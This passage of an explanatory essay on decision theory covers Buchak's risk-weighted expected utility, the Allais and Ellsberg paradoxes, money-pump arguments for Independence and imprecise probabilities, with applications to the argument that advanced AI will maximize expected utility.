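| Risk function | Shape | Value of an even chance of $100 or $0 | Value of the $1, $2 or $4 gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p² | convex | $25.00 | $1.38 |
| r(p) = p | linear | $50.00 | $2.00 |
| r(p) = √p | concave | $70.71 | $2.71 |

Agents with a convex risk function are risk-averse in Buchak's sense. The more likely a good result already is, the more weight a given increase in its probability adds. With r(p) = p², raising the chance of a prize from 0 to 10% adds 0.01 to its weight, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.19. With a linear function, the theory reduces to expected utility, and an agent with a concave one cares more about the best outcomes. An agent with r(p) = 0 for every p below 1 judges a gamble only by its worst outcome. Whatever the risk function, an agent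 never values a gamble below its worst outcome or above its best, and increasing the chance of a good result never makes a gamble worse.

The formula descends mainly from anticipated utility theory, which the economist John Quiggin published in 1982. Economists call such theories rank-dependent because the weight of an outcome depends on its rank as well as its probability. Quiggin took the probabilities as given, whereas Buchak uses the agent's own degrees of belief. Her representation theorem derives a unique risk function from the agent's preferences, in addition to the probabilities and utilities that Savage derived. She replaces the sure-thing principle with weaker conditions, one of which applies only among gambles that rank the possible events in the same order.

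*Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (Neth 2019) explains how an observer could tell a convex risk function from pessimistic beliefs. Someone who values money linearly might pay at most 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 on heads. They might believe that heads has a 10% chance, or they might think it more likely and be averse to risk. If they don't care whether the dollar is on heads or on tails, they must think the two equally likely. Their probability for heads is then 1/2, so the 10-cent limit means that r(1/2) = 0.1.

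An agent with a risk function can be cautious about small bets without the consequences that Rabin derived. Suppose it values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p². It values an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −$47.50, so it refuses the bet. But it will risk $1,000 on the same odds for any gain above $3,000. Rabin's original argument doesn't apply to this agent, though Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, prove that similar arguments apply to non-expected-utility theories in general. Rabin suspected that much of people's caution over small bets comes from a special dislike of losses, but Buchak's formula does not treat losses differently from gains.

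### The Allais choices again

Take an agent with r(p) = p² for whom nothing has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1 and $5 million has utility 2. The 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, and the 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, so the agent prefers the chance of $5 million. In the mixed lottery, the chance of getting at least $1 million is 99% and the chance of getting $5 million is 10%. The lottery scores

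0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × (2 − 1) = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901.

The sure million scores 1, so the agent prefers it to the mixed lottery. These are the preferences Allais described. An expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities also chooses the 10% chance of $5 million (expected utility 0.2, against 0.11), but it prefers the mixed lottery to the sure million (1.09, against 1).

The difference comes from ticket 1. Raising the chance of winning from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to the weight of the prize, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021. The formula thus captures Allais's idea that a 1% chance of nothing counts for more when it is the only chance of nothing.

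A convex risk function does not by itself guarantee both preferences. With r(p) = p², the agent has both only if the utility of $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99. If the agent valued money linearly, so that $5 million had utility 5, the mixed lottery would score 0.9801 + 0.01 × 4 = 1.0201, and the agent would choose it over the sure million.

Thoma and Weisberg raise a more basic difficulty in *No escape from Allais* (2019). They argue that REU theory applies only to outcomes that describe everything the agent cares about, and that it cannot easily produce the usual Allais preferences in this "grand world" setting. Someone who wins a million dollars still doesn't know how their health or career will turn out, so the sure million is a gamble over better and worse lives and lacks the certainty that gave ticket 1 its special weight. Buchak has offered two replies, and Thoma and Weisberg dispute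 both. If they are right, REU theory loses much of its advantage in explaining the Allais preferences, which are the most famous evidence for it. This does not favor expected utility theory, which cannot produce those preferences in the grand world either, provided that the rest of the winner's life does not depend on which ticket comes up.

### Why Buchak thinks this is rational

Buchak takes decision theory to be about instrumental rationality, meaning the choice of suitable means to one's ends. An agent has to judge how much it values each possible result and how likely each action is to bring that result about. In Buchak's view, these judgments are not enough to determine what the agent should do. Suppose one action guarantees something fairly good and another might lead to something much better. Two people could agree on every utility and probability but disagree about which action better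 serves their aim of getting as much as they can, because one gives priority to a high minimum and the other to a high maximum. The risk function represents this further judgment, which is neither a belief about the world nor a desire for a particular result.

Expected utility theory also settles this question, but it requires everyone to settle it the same way, by maximizing the average. Buchak argues that rationality does not dictate a single attitude to risk, just as it does not dictate a single set of desires. She claims only that risk-weighted preferences are permissible, so she does not consider people who maximize expected utility irrational.

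Buchak's opponents can grant that an agent's ends and beliefs don't settle how to evaluate a gamble, and argue that the sure-thing principle does. They can say that only one ticket will come up, and the prizes on the other 99 don't make it any better or worse. Buchak's answer assumes that an agent chooses a whole gamble, and that a guarantee is a feature of the whole gamble that no single ticket has. Neither side can prove its starting point, which is one reason so much of the debate is about whether agents like Bob do worse in sequences of choices, where both sides might agree on what counts as a loss.

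The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has tried to resolve the dispute by treating the value an agent gives to an option as an estimate of how well it will turn out. Suppose one bet pays 100 units of utility on heads, another pays 100 on tails, and a third option gives 50 for certain. An expected-utility maximizer values all three at 50. An agent with r(p) = p² values them at 25, 25 and 50. If the coin lands heads, the squared errors total 50² + 50² = 5,000 for the first agent and 75² + 25² = 6,250 for the second. The totals are the same if it lands tails, so the risk-weighted values are less accurate however the coin lands.

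Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, replies that the risk-averse agent still makes no bad choice, since it takes the sure 50 and neither bet is better than that in every case. She thinks an agent needs values to rank its options, and that these values need not be forecasts. She concedes that we can no longer see such an agent as trying to estimate the value of its options accurately, at least if accuracy means the same thing for good results as for bad ones.

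### Redescribing the outcomes

Another objection is that the Allais preferences are rational but don't conflict with expected utility theory. A player who draws ticket 1 in the mixed lottery gets nothing after turning down a certain million, and will probably regret it. In the 10% gamble, the same ticket brings less regret, since the player was likely to get nothing anyway. If "nothing, with regret" is a different outcome from "nothing", it can have a lower utility, and the proof that no utility function fits the preferences fails. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, regret must lower utility by more than 9 units, or nine times the difference between nothing and $1 million. The reduction can be much smaller if the agent values $5 million only slightly more than $1 million.

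Critics reply that this makes the axioms too easy to satisfy. In the new description, the two choices no longer have matching results on ticket 1, so the sure-thing principle doesn't apply and nobody can violate it. The psychologist Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that without limits on such reinterpretation, "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". The philosopher John Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, but applying this limit requires a prior view of which preferences are rational. Reinterpretation also allows an observer to explain a choice by a regret that the person never felt. Bob, for example, may expect no regret and simply want a guarantee.

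Baccelli and Mongin tested the regret explanation by applying existing theories of regret to all the outcomes. A player who takes the sure million may also regret it if one of tickets 2 to 11 is drawn, since the mixed lottery would have paid $5 million. In most theories of regret, the player compares the options ticket by ticket. On each ticket the possible regrets are the same in both of Allais's choices, so these theories satisfy the sure-thing principle but do not produce his preferences. In theories of disappointment, the player compares a result with what the same gamble might have paid on other tickets. Winning nothing is then worse in the mixed lottery, which pays $1.39 million on average, than in the 10% gamble, which pays $500,000 on average. These theories produce the preferences but violate the sure-thing principle. Supporters of the redescription wanted to keep both the preferences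 and the principle, and neither kind of theory does so.

Another reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Broome, is that redescribing outcomes forces agents to rank impossible options. Savage's theory requires agents to rank all acts, including those that yield the same outcome in every state. If "nothing, after a gamble that would probably have paid a million" is an outcome, agents must rank an act that is certain to yield it. No such act is possible, because a gamble that was certain to yield nothing could not have been likely to pay a million.

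Pettigrew's own redescription, in *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, is more systematic and does not mention regret. He assigns utilities to pairs of an outcome and the option that produced it, so $1 million from the mixed lottery differs from $1 million for certain. To get the utility of a pair, he multiplies the outcome's ordinary utility by the weight REU gives the outcome, then divides by the outcome's probability. The expected utility of the redescribed gamble then always equals the REU of the original. The table applies his method to the mixed lottery, with r(p) = p² and the same utilities as before.

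| Result of the mixed lottery | Probability | Factor | New utility | New utility if all the ordinary utilities are 1 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 1.99 | 0 | −1.99 |
| $1 million | 0.89 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0 |
| $5 million | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Expected utility | | | 0.9901 | −0.0099 |

Buchak had argued that any redescription faces a dilemma. Each pair belongs to only one option, so if the utilities of the pairs can be anything, almost any beliefs and desires will fit an agent's choices. If the utilities are restricted enough to prevent this, no consistent assignment exists. She concedes that Pettigrew found one, but objects that his utilities do not correspond to anything recognizable in the agent's preferences. In the table's fourth column, $5 million from the mixed lottery is worth less than $1 million from the same lottery. Lowering all the ordinary utilities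 by 1 should change nothing, since their zero point is arbitrary, but it reverses the order of the two prizes, as the last column shows.

Buchak also objects that utilities should attach only to ends, and that Pettigrew's pairs mix ends with means. Pettigrew answers that people care how a result comes about; for example, someone may think a death worse if they caused it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz also favors keeping the expected utility rule and constraining the utility function, though he allows that changing the rule may be more convenient for some purposes.

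### Redescription and the coherence argument

A defender of the coherence argument might use the same strategy and say that an AI with a convex risk function is really maximizing expected utility over redescribed outcomes. If there are no limits on redescription, the same is true of any AI whose preferences we can represent by giving each option a number. Whatever probabilities we assume, we can assign utilities to an option's outcomes so that its expected utility equals its number. The claim that advanced AI will maximize expected utility would then be trivially true, since it would apply equally to a machine that always takes the gamble with the best average and to one that always protects itself against the worst case. As Pettigrew acknowledges, utilities this unconstrained would not let an observer predict an agent's future choices from its past ones. Bales rejects the INFORMATIVENESS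 premise on similar grounds.

Counting risks as part of the outcome would also weaken the argument's first premise. In Yudkowsky's example, a player pays to move a switch and pays again to move it back. The player has lost two cents for nothing only if the prize at the end is the same as the one at the start. If the outcome includes the risks the player ran along the way, the two cents may have bought something.

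Pettigrew's constraint on utilities would restore some content to the claim, but the claim would then cover every agent that follows Buchak's theory. Suppose an AI can exchange resources worth 1 unit of utility to it for the mixed lottery. On the ordinary reading, an expected-utility maximizer with the utilities used above accepts the exchange. On Pettigrew's reading, it accepts if r(p) = p and refuses if r(p) = p². An observer would have to know the AI's risk function to predict the choice, and the coherence argument provides no information about that function.

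## Whether risk-weighted agents can be exploited

An agent that follows Buchak's theory ranks all gambles completely and without cycles, so the dean's scheme with the three contracts would not work on it. But the agent violates Independence, so it can end up paying for something it could have had for free, depending on how it handles a sequence of choices.

### A guarantee with an option to gamble

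The agent from the Allais example has r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. It now holds a contract that pays $1 million whichever of 100 numbered tickets is drawn. If the drawn ticket is one of the first 11, the organizers will say so without revealing its number. The agent may then exchange its $1 million for a lottery that pays $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and nothing on ticket 1. It knows all of this in advance.

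If the agent plans to refuse the exchange, it is certain of $1 million, which is worth 1. If it plans to accept, it faces the mixed lottery from the Allais paradox, which is worth 0.9901. So before the draw it prefers to refuse. But if a low ticket comes up, the lottery now pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and is worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65, while the million is still worth 1. The agent then prefers to accept.

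The agent's utilities and risk function have stayed the same, but the probabilities have changed. Before the draw, the extra $4 million has a 10% chance and so a weight of only 0.01, which does not make up for the 0.0199 the agent loses by giving up its guarantee. After a low ticket, the extra $4 million has a 91% chance and a weight of 0.83, and the agent loses only 0.17 by giving up the guarantee. The agent therefore lacks *dynamic consistency*, which means still preferring to follow an earlier plan when the time comes to act on it.

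Now suppose that before the draw the organizers offer to cancel the exchange for $5,000. If utility is linear in money below $1 million, paying leaves the agent with $995,000 for certain, which is worth 0.995. The agent can predict that if it doesn't pay, it will accept the exchange after a low ticket, so not paying amounts to choosing the mixed lottery, worth 0.9901. It therefore pays, even though refusing both the cancellation and the exchange would have given it the full $1 million whatever the ticket. This is a money pump because the agent knew the offers in advance and still followed a dominated plan.

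The agent would pay up to $9,900, since $990,100 for certain is worth 0.9901. It would pay more if its utility curve below $1 million were concave or if it were more averse to risk. With r(p) = p³, for example, the mixed lottery is worth 0.9713 and the limit is about $28,700. But the organizers can collect this payment only once in each such sequence, and they take a risk to get it. If the agent did not pay and later accepted the exchange, the organizers would lose $390,000 on average.

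The agent pays to avoid an option with an average payoff of about $4.5 million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such losses can be interpreted as an aversion to having more future choices.

An expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities has no reason to pay. It values a plan at 0.89 × 1 plus 0.11 times the value of the option it will choose after a low ticket, so the better option at the later choice always makes the better plan. Here the lottery is worth 1.82 at the later choice and the plan to accept it is worth 1.09, so the agent prefers the lottery both when it plans and when it later chooses.

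### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice

The risk-weighted agent paid because it predicted its later choice and adapted to it. Decision theorists call this *sophisticated choice* and contrast it with two other ways of making a sequence of choices. Under *myopic choice*, an agent treats each choice as if it were the only one it would make. Under *resolute choice*, an agent adopts the plan it ranks best at the start and keeps to it.

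| Way of choosing | Response to the $5,000 offer | Response to the exchange after a low ticket | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | refuses | accepts | the mixed lottery |
| Sophisticated | pays | does not face it | $995,000 for certain |
| Resolute | refuses | refuses | $1 million for certain |

The myopic agent refuses to pay because it compares a contract for $1 million with a contract for $995,000 and overlooks the exchange. It ends up with the mixed lottery, which it ranked below the sure million at the start. The lottery may pay $5 million, so this result is not dominated. But a sequence of offers like the one in Yudkowsky's switch example does exploit the myopic agent. Suppose its contract starts as the mixed lottery. It can pay $1,000 to change this to the sure million before the draw, and another $1,000 to change back after a low ticket. It accepts both offers, which leaves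 it $1,000 poorer after a high ticket and $2,000 poorer after a low one than if it had refused both.

A sophisticated agent avoids this trap by foreseeing the second payment. Foresight ensures that the agent never makes a plan it will later abandon, but the best plan it expects to carry out may still be a dominated one. The agent may therefore still be vulnerable to other money pumps, although some writers conclude otherwise.

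Gustafsson distinguishes myopic choice from *naive* choice, in which an agent compares whole plans and starts on the best one without considering whether it will follow through. In the original sequence, a naive agent also refuses to pay and then accepts the exchange.

The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates sophisticated choice with Ulysses, who knows that the sirens' song will make him want to stay on their island and so has his crew tie him to the mast. The $5,000 payment serves the same purpose for the risk-weighted agent. Unlike Ulysses, this agent expects to endorse the same utilities and risk function at every stage, but it still cannot rely on itself to keep to its plan.

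### Gustafsson's argument for Independence

The ticket sequence is a case of a general money pump that Gustafsson uses to defend Independence. It works on any agent that prefers X to Y but prefers a mixture of Y and Z to a mixture of X and Z in the same proportions. Here X is the lottery after a low ticket, Y is the million the agent could keep instead, and Z is the million it receives after a high ticket. The argument depends on several premises.

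| Premise | What it means in this case |
|---|---|
| Foresight | The agent knows all the offers and predicts that it would accept the exchange |
| Separability | After a low ticket, the agent compares the million with the lottery as if the sequence began there |
| No commitment | The agent can make sure of refusing the exchange only by paying the $5,000 |
| Margins | An agent that prefers a sure million to the mixed lottery also prefers some slightly smaller sum to it |
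| No needless payments | A rational agent does not pay for what it could have kept for free |
| Possible cases count | Preferences that would lead to such a payment in some possible case are irrational, even if the case never arises |

The premises of foresight, separability, no commitment and margins are enough to predict that the agent will pay. The other two premises are needed only to conclude that its preferences are irrational. Someone predicting how AI systems will behave must therefore show that the first four premises are true of those systems, but not the other two.

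Gustafsson also assumes Completeness, but this basic argument doesn't depend on it. The argument shows only that mixing must not reverse a preference. Expected utility theory requires the full Independence axiom, under which the preference must remain after mixing. An agent could violate that axiom without reversing the preference, by being indifferent between the two mixtures or by having a preferential gap between them.

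Gustafsson handles indifference between the mixtures by making X slightly worse. If the change is small enough, the agent still prefers X to Y but now prefers the mixture with Y to the mixture with X, so the money pump applies. This step assumes Transitivity and assumes that making one prize worse makes the whole mixture worse. He rules out the gap by assuming Completeness, which he defends separately. Rejecting Completeness would not help the risk-weighted agent, because its ranking is complete and its preference between the mixtures is reversed.

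Another of Gustafsson's money pumps needs only the two Allais preferences, so it also works against an agent that would keep the million after a low ticket. Suppose a contract gives the agent an 11% chance of $1 million if a fair coin lands heads, and the mixed lottery if it lands tails. After heads, the agent can pay $2,000 to swap its 11% chance for a 10% chance of $5 million. After tails, it can pay $2,000 to swap the mixed lottery for the sure million. An agent with r(p) = p² and utility linear in small sums would pay in either case.

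At the start, the agent has a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, with or without the exchanges. So if someone offers at that point to cancel both exchanges for $1,000, the agent accepts to avoid paying $2,000 for them. It could have kept the original contract for free by refusing everything. Gustafsson has to assume that an agent prefers paying $1,000 to paying $2,000 when its chances are otherwise the same, and he notes that Buchak accepts a stronger principle.

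### Hammond's argument

In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), the economist Peter Hammond derived Independence without using an exploiter. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) restates the argument in terms of mistakes that an agent could have foreseen.

He illustrates this kind of mistake with a story that Savage told after finding that his own answers to Allais's questions violated Independence. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would raise the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trivial. The man then realizes that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. His judgment of the radio should not depend on whether he buys it with the car.

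Hammond considers decision trees, which are diagrams of all the choices and chance events that an agent may face. He requires the agent to have some way of behaving in every finite tree. He also assumes separability, which means that the agent treats what remains of a tree as a new tree. Finally, the consequences of its behavior must depend only on which consequences were available, not on how the tree arranged them. Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) quotes Hammond as writing that "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant" to the consequences of acceptable behavior.

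An agent with the Allais preferences cannot meet all these conditions. If it chooses once, before the draw, between a sure $1 million and the mixed lottery, it takes the sure million. The staged version without the $5,000 offer has the same two possible results, so the agent must end up with the sure million there too, which means refusing the exchange after a low ticket. Separability then requires it to choose $1 million over a 10/11 chance of $5 million when that is the only choice it faces, but in that case it prefers the lottery.

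Hammond proves that an agent can meet his conditions if and only if its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy Independence and a version of the sure-thing principle. Completeness follows almost immediately because he defines preferences by choices. He must add continuity and some technical conditions to get expected utility.

Sophisticated and resolute agents violate different conditions. A sophisticated agent satisfies separability, but its results depend on how the decision tree is arranged. It gets the sure million if it chooses once and the mixed lottery if it chooses in stages. A resolute agent gets the sure million in both versions but violates separability. An agent that satisfies Independence has no conflict between its plans and its later choices. Hill (2020) disputes this framework, arguing that standard treatments misstate the principle of dynamic consistency and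 that a better statement of it does not conflict with non-expected-utility theories.

### Whether past risks still count

The economist Mark Machina rejects separability in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). He holds that risks an agent has already borne can still matter to what it should do next. If an agent values a gamble as a whole, it has no reason to start valuing the remaining part on its own once some of the uncertainty has passed.

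On this view, the agent with a low ticket still regards the exchange as part of the gamble it faced before the draw. It refuses, because accepting would complete the mixed lottery, worth 0.9901, while refusing would complete the sure million, worth 1. Because it can predict this, it also declines to pay the $5,000. It gets the same million as a resolute agent but never has to choose against its preferences, since they take its history into account.

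Machina supports this with an example about a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either. Abigail wins the toss. If the mother now considered only what was still possible, she would want to toss again, since she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. Instead she gives Abigail the treat, which seems rational.

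Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness. An outcome should include everything an agent cares about, so Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it through favoritism. The mother can then judge her remaining options without giving any weight to a lost possibility. The risk-weighted agent can't be defended in the same way. Once the agent draws a low ticket, the chance of a high one is gone, and Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about lost chances for their own sake, just as it is to care about sunk costs.

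He acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice, because it restricts what an agent may rationally care about. Formal axioms alone do not show that Machina's agent is making a mistake. The restriction is also a problem for anyone who defends expected utility theory by saying that people with the Allais preferences want to avoid regret, since regret depends on options no longer available.

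### Acting against a present preference

McClennen's version of resolute choice is the best-known alternative. His agent decides before the draw to refuse the exchange, and refuses it after a low ticket because that was the plan. It gets $1 million whatever happens, which is $5,000 more than the sophisticated agent gets. It is hard to explain what the agent prefers when it refuses. If it would rather have the lottery, it seems to be choosing the option it considers worse.

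One answer is that the agent does choose against its preference and is right to do so. Gustafsson attributes this position to the philosopher David Gauthier and to Buchak, in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). The position fits her view, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, that a risk function is part of an agent's strategy for realizing its aims as a whole. An agent with such a strategy has a reason to judge its later choices by their role in that strategy.

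In her Stanford Encyclopedia entry on rival theories, Buchak describes a more general pair of responses to arguments like Hammond's. Defenders of a rival theory can argue that its followers do not suffer the alleged problem, or that it is acceptable if they do. In the ticket example, the first response is that a risk-weighted agent will keep to its plan. The second is that an agent unable to keep to its plan acts sensibly when it pays $5,000 to avoid a gamble it does not want.

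Gustafsson objects that an agent's preferences should already reflect everything it cares about, including the value of keeping to plans. If an agent with such preferences still prefers to deviate, following the plan is irrational. The plan was a good means to the agent's ends when the agent adopted it, but after a low ticket a better means is available, and the reason for adopting the plan no longer applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly suggests that choosing against one's preferences to follow an earlier plan would "defy the very notion of preference".

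A resolute agent could instead change its preferences when it adopts a plan, so that after a low ticket it wants to keep the million. Gustafsson thinks this concedes the money-pump argument, because if an agent has to change its preferences to escape exploitation, the original ones were probably irrational. But the agent can still rank whole plans by risk-weighted expected utility and change only its later preferences to fit the plan it chose, so it need not become an expected-utility maximizer.

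The agent might also value steadfastness for its own sake. It may then refuse the exchange because it prefers getting a million and keeping its plan to getting the lottery and breaking its plan. Gustafsson objects that merely having made a plan gives the agent no reason to stick to it when it can see that deviating would serve it better.

The dispute depends partly on what a preference is. If an agent's preference is its final judgment about what to do now, a resolute agent that prefers the lottery but keeps the million is acting irrationally. But the figures of 1.65 and 1 represent only how the agent ranks the two options when the choice isn't part of a plan. An agent can rank them this way and still judge that, in the middle of a plan, it should do what the plan requires. This judgment may be unusual, but it isn't contradictory, and people make similar ones when they keep a promise that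 has become inconvenient. Gustafsson's objection then amounts to saying that the plan is not a good enough reason to keep the million, which a defender of resolute choice can deny.

Resolute choice may also be rational without being required. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), grants that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser but argues that what it is rational for an agent to do now depends on the options it has now, so rationality does not require it to keep to its plan. He also questions whether being open to exploitation always proves an agent irrational. If it does not, a sophisticated agent that pays the $5,000 may have made no mistake and may simply be unlucky in its combination of preferences and circumstances.

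### Agents that bind themselves or choose policies

An AI is exposed to this money pump only if its actual choices satisfy separability. Bales finds it plausible that the existing money-pump arguments about rational agents also apply to AI.

For Independence, this requires an AI to choose between $1 million and the lottery in the same way whether the choice comes on its own or in the middle of a plan. A resolute AI would take the lottery if offered the choice on its own but keep the million if it had planned to, so no single ranking of the two options would describe its behavior. There is no technical obstacle to building such an AI, since a program can store its plan and consult it at each step.

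An AI might also be able to bind itself to a plan. Some philosophers have claimed that adopting a plan removes a person's ability to deviate from it, but Gustafsson finds this implausible because people can usually still change their minds. A machine could actually remove its ability to deviate, for example by handing the later choice to a simple program that always refuses the exchange. If this cost nothing, the agent would have its full million and no reason to pay the organizers.

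Gustafsson points out that binding oneself is a further option, so it belongs in the decision tree. An agent could still be exploited in a tree where that option is missing or expensive. This is a good reply if the question is whether the agent is rational, since one possible case of exploitation is enough to count against it. It matters less for predicting what will happen in the cases an AI is likely to meet. If an AI can bind itself using $10 worth of computing, it loses at most $10 in the ticket sequence, rather than up to $9,900.

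Expected-utility maximizers can also benefit from committing themselves in advance. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver who is good at judging whether people will keep their word finds someone stranded in the desert, and will take them to town only if they will pay on arrival. An expected-utility maximizer that cares only about its own survival and money, and that chooses afresh in town, would not pay after the ride, so the driver would leave it behind. An agent that could commit itself to paying would survive. Developers or AI systems may therefore have reasons to give up separability that are unrelated to attitudes to risk.

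An agent could go further and choose a whole *policy*, a rule that specifies an action for every situation it might face. It would evaluate the policies at the start and then carry out the best one. In the ticket sequence, refusing both offers is worth 1, paying is worth 0.995, and refusing to pay but accepting the exchange is worth 0.9901, so the agent refuses both offers. If its later actions only carry out the policy, it never weighs the million against the lottery after a low ticket, and the objection that it acts against its present preference mostly does not apply.

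The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant has doubted on these grounds that agents that choose policies must satisfy Independence. Bales mentions in a note that Garrabrant (2022) thinks the coherence argument fails under a particular rival to causal and evidential decision theory, the two standard accounts of how an agent should evaluate its acts. In alignment research, the main theories of this kind are called *updateless*, because the agent acts on the policy that looked best before it learned where in the tree it was. Hammond's argument does not apply to such an agent, because the agent does not treat the rest of the tree as a new problem.

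But choosing policies does not give an agent a reason to violate Independence, because the agent could also rank policies by expected utility. Garrabrant's point removes an argument for the axiom, but an agent would still need a reason to give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

One drawback of choosing whole plans is that an agent's choice can depend on when it made its plan. Suppose two agents have the same risk function, utilities and low ticket. The one that planned before the draw keeps its million, while the one that came into existence after the announcement takes the lottery. Someone who knew everything about their present options could not predict this difference.

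Risk-weighted agents also generally need more computation to choose a plan. A decision tree with 30 separate yes-or-no choices has more than a billion plans. An expected-utility maximizer can work backward and settle each choice once. A risk-weighted agent generally can't, because the value of one choice depends on the rest of the plan, although it may find shortcuts in particular cases.

An agent that ranks all its available plans by risk-weighted expected utility, and carries out the best, is safe from money pumps provided that its risk function r always increases with probability, as p² does. Suppose one plan dominates another, giving a better result in some states with positive probability and a worse result in none. It then gives at least as high a chance of reaching any level of utility, and a higher chance of reaching some levels. Because r always increases, the dominant plan has the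 higher risk-weighted expected utility, so the agent never follows a dominated one. If r is flat in places, as it is for an agent that looks only at the worst outcome, a dominated plan can tie for first place, and the agent needs a rule for breaking ties.

A risk-weighted agent that satisfies separability can be exploited, unlike one that applies risk-weighted expected utility to whole plans. When prizes can be any amount of money, every risk function other than r(p) = p produces some violation of Independence. Gustafsson's method turns that violation into a money pump against an agent that has foresight but cannot bind itself to a plan.

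## Imprecise probabilities and ambiguity aversion

Buchak's risk function changes how an agent uses its probabilities, but the agent still has an exact probability for every event. Other alternatives to expected utility theory are meant for agents that lack exact probabilities, or that dislike betting when they don't know the odds.

### Evidence that does not settle a number

In 1982 Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin described someone who may bet on three tennis matches. She knows the players in the first match well and knows that they are equally good. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she knows that one player is much better but not which one. Her information doesn't favor either player in any match, so if she has to give each player a probability of winning, it should always be 50%. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it seems rational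 for her to bet only on the first match. The 50% figure doesn't show how much evidence she has for it.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a case where even 50% has no support. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? Nobody has statistics on such bags, and nothing about the case makes the possibilities symmetrical. Many philosophers, though not Elga, think that any exact answer would be arbitrary and that a reasonable degree of belief would cover a range, such as 10% to 80%. On their view, more computing power would not help, because a much cleverer person with the same evidence would have no better grounds for an exact figure. Elga quotes James Joyce, who holds that imprecise degrees of belief "are the proper response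 to unspecific evidence".

The usual model represents the agent's beliefs by the set of all probability functions that the evidence does not rule out. The lowest and highest probabilities that these functions assign to an event are the endpoints of an interval. If the set contains only one function, the agent has ordinary precise probabilities, and if it contains every possible function, the agent is completely ignorant.

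A set of probabilities can carry more information than the interval it yields. For the match between two unknown players, the set might contain every chance of victory from 5% to 95%. For the match in which one player is much better, it might contain only chances close to 5% or close to 95%. The interval is the same in both cases. Many theories erase this difference by assuming that the set is convex, meaning it also contains every weighted average of its members.

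### Belief and choice

The view that evidence may not settle a precise probability is about belief, whereas ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds, is about choice. The *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) similarly divides the standard theory into the thesis that a probability function can represent rational belief and the thesis that rational agents maximize expected utility.

Someone can accept imprecise probabilities without disliking unknown odds. Suppose her probability that the next object is toothpaste is the interval from 10% to 80%, and she bets as if it were the midpoint, 45%. She will pay up to $45 for a ticket worth $100 if the object is toothpaste, the same as for a ticket with a known 45% chance of winning $100. Elga objects that if the evidence can't determine an exact probability, it would be strange for it to determine an exact price. She could answer that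 betting at the midpoint is only her policy, and that the evidence would allow other policies.

A person can also dislike unknown odds while having exact probabilities. She might give heads a 50% probability both for a coin she has tossed thousands of times and for one nobody has tested, yet prefer to bet on the tested coin. Economists call unknown odds *ambiguity* and this preference *ambiguity aversion*. According to Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad*, the economic literature treats this aversion as a matter of taste, like an attitude to risk.

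### The Ellsberg urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg published the best-known example of ambiguity aversion. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and there are four possible bets.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
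| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer the red bet to the black bet, and the black-or-yellow bet to the red-or-yellow bet. Both times they choose the bet with a known chance of winning, which is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black or yellow.

These preferences violate the sure-thing principle. If a yellow ball is drawn, the red and black bets both pay nothing, and the other two bets both pay $100. Under the principle, the payoff on a yellow ball should not affect either choice, and apart from that payoff the two choices are identical.

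No probabilities fit both preferences. An expected-utility maximizer that prefers $100 to nothing will choose the red bet over the black one only if it thinks red more likely than black, and black or yellow over red or yellow only if it thinks black more likely than red. The shape of its utility curve makes no difference, since there are only two prizes. Buchak's theory can't explain these preferences either, because an agent with a risk function prefers one such bet to another only if it thinks that bet more likely to win. In this respect, the Ellsberg paradox is a deeper challenge than the Allais paradox, which doesn't call the agent's probabilities into question.

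Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve report in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?* that experiments typically find the pattern Ellsberg described. In their own experiments, they look for the probability of red at which people are indifferent between bets with known and unknown odds. Someone who treats black and yellow alike and is not averse to ambiguity should be indifferent between betting on red and betting on black when a third of the balls are red. Someone with a stronger aversion to ambiguity should become indifferent at a probability further below a third.

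### Rules that rank every bet

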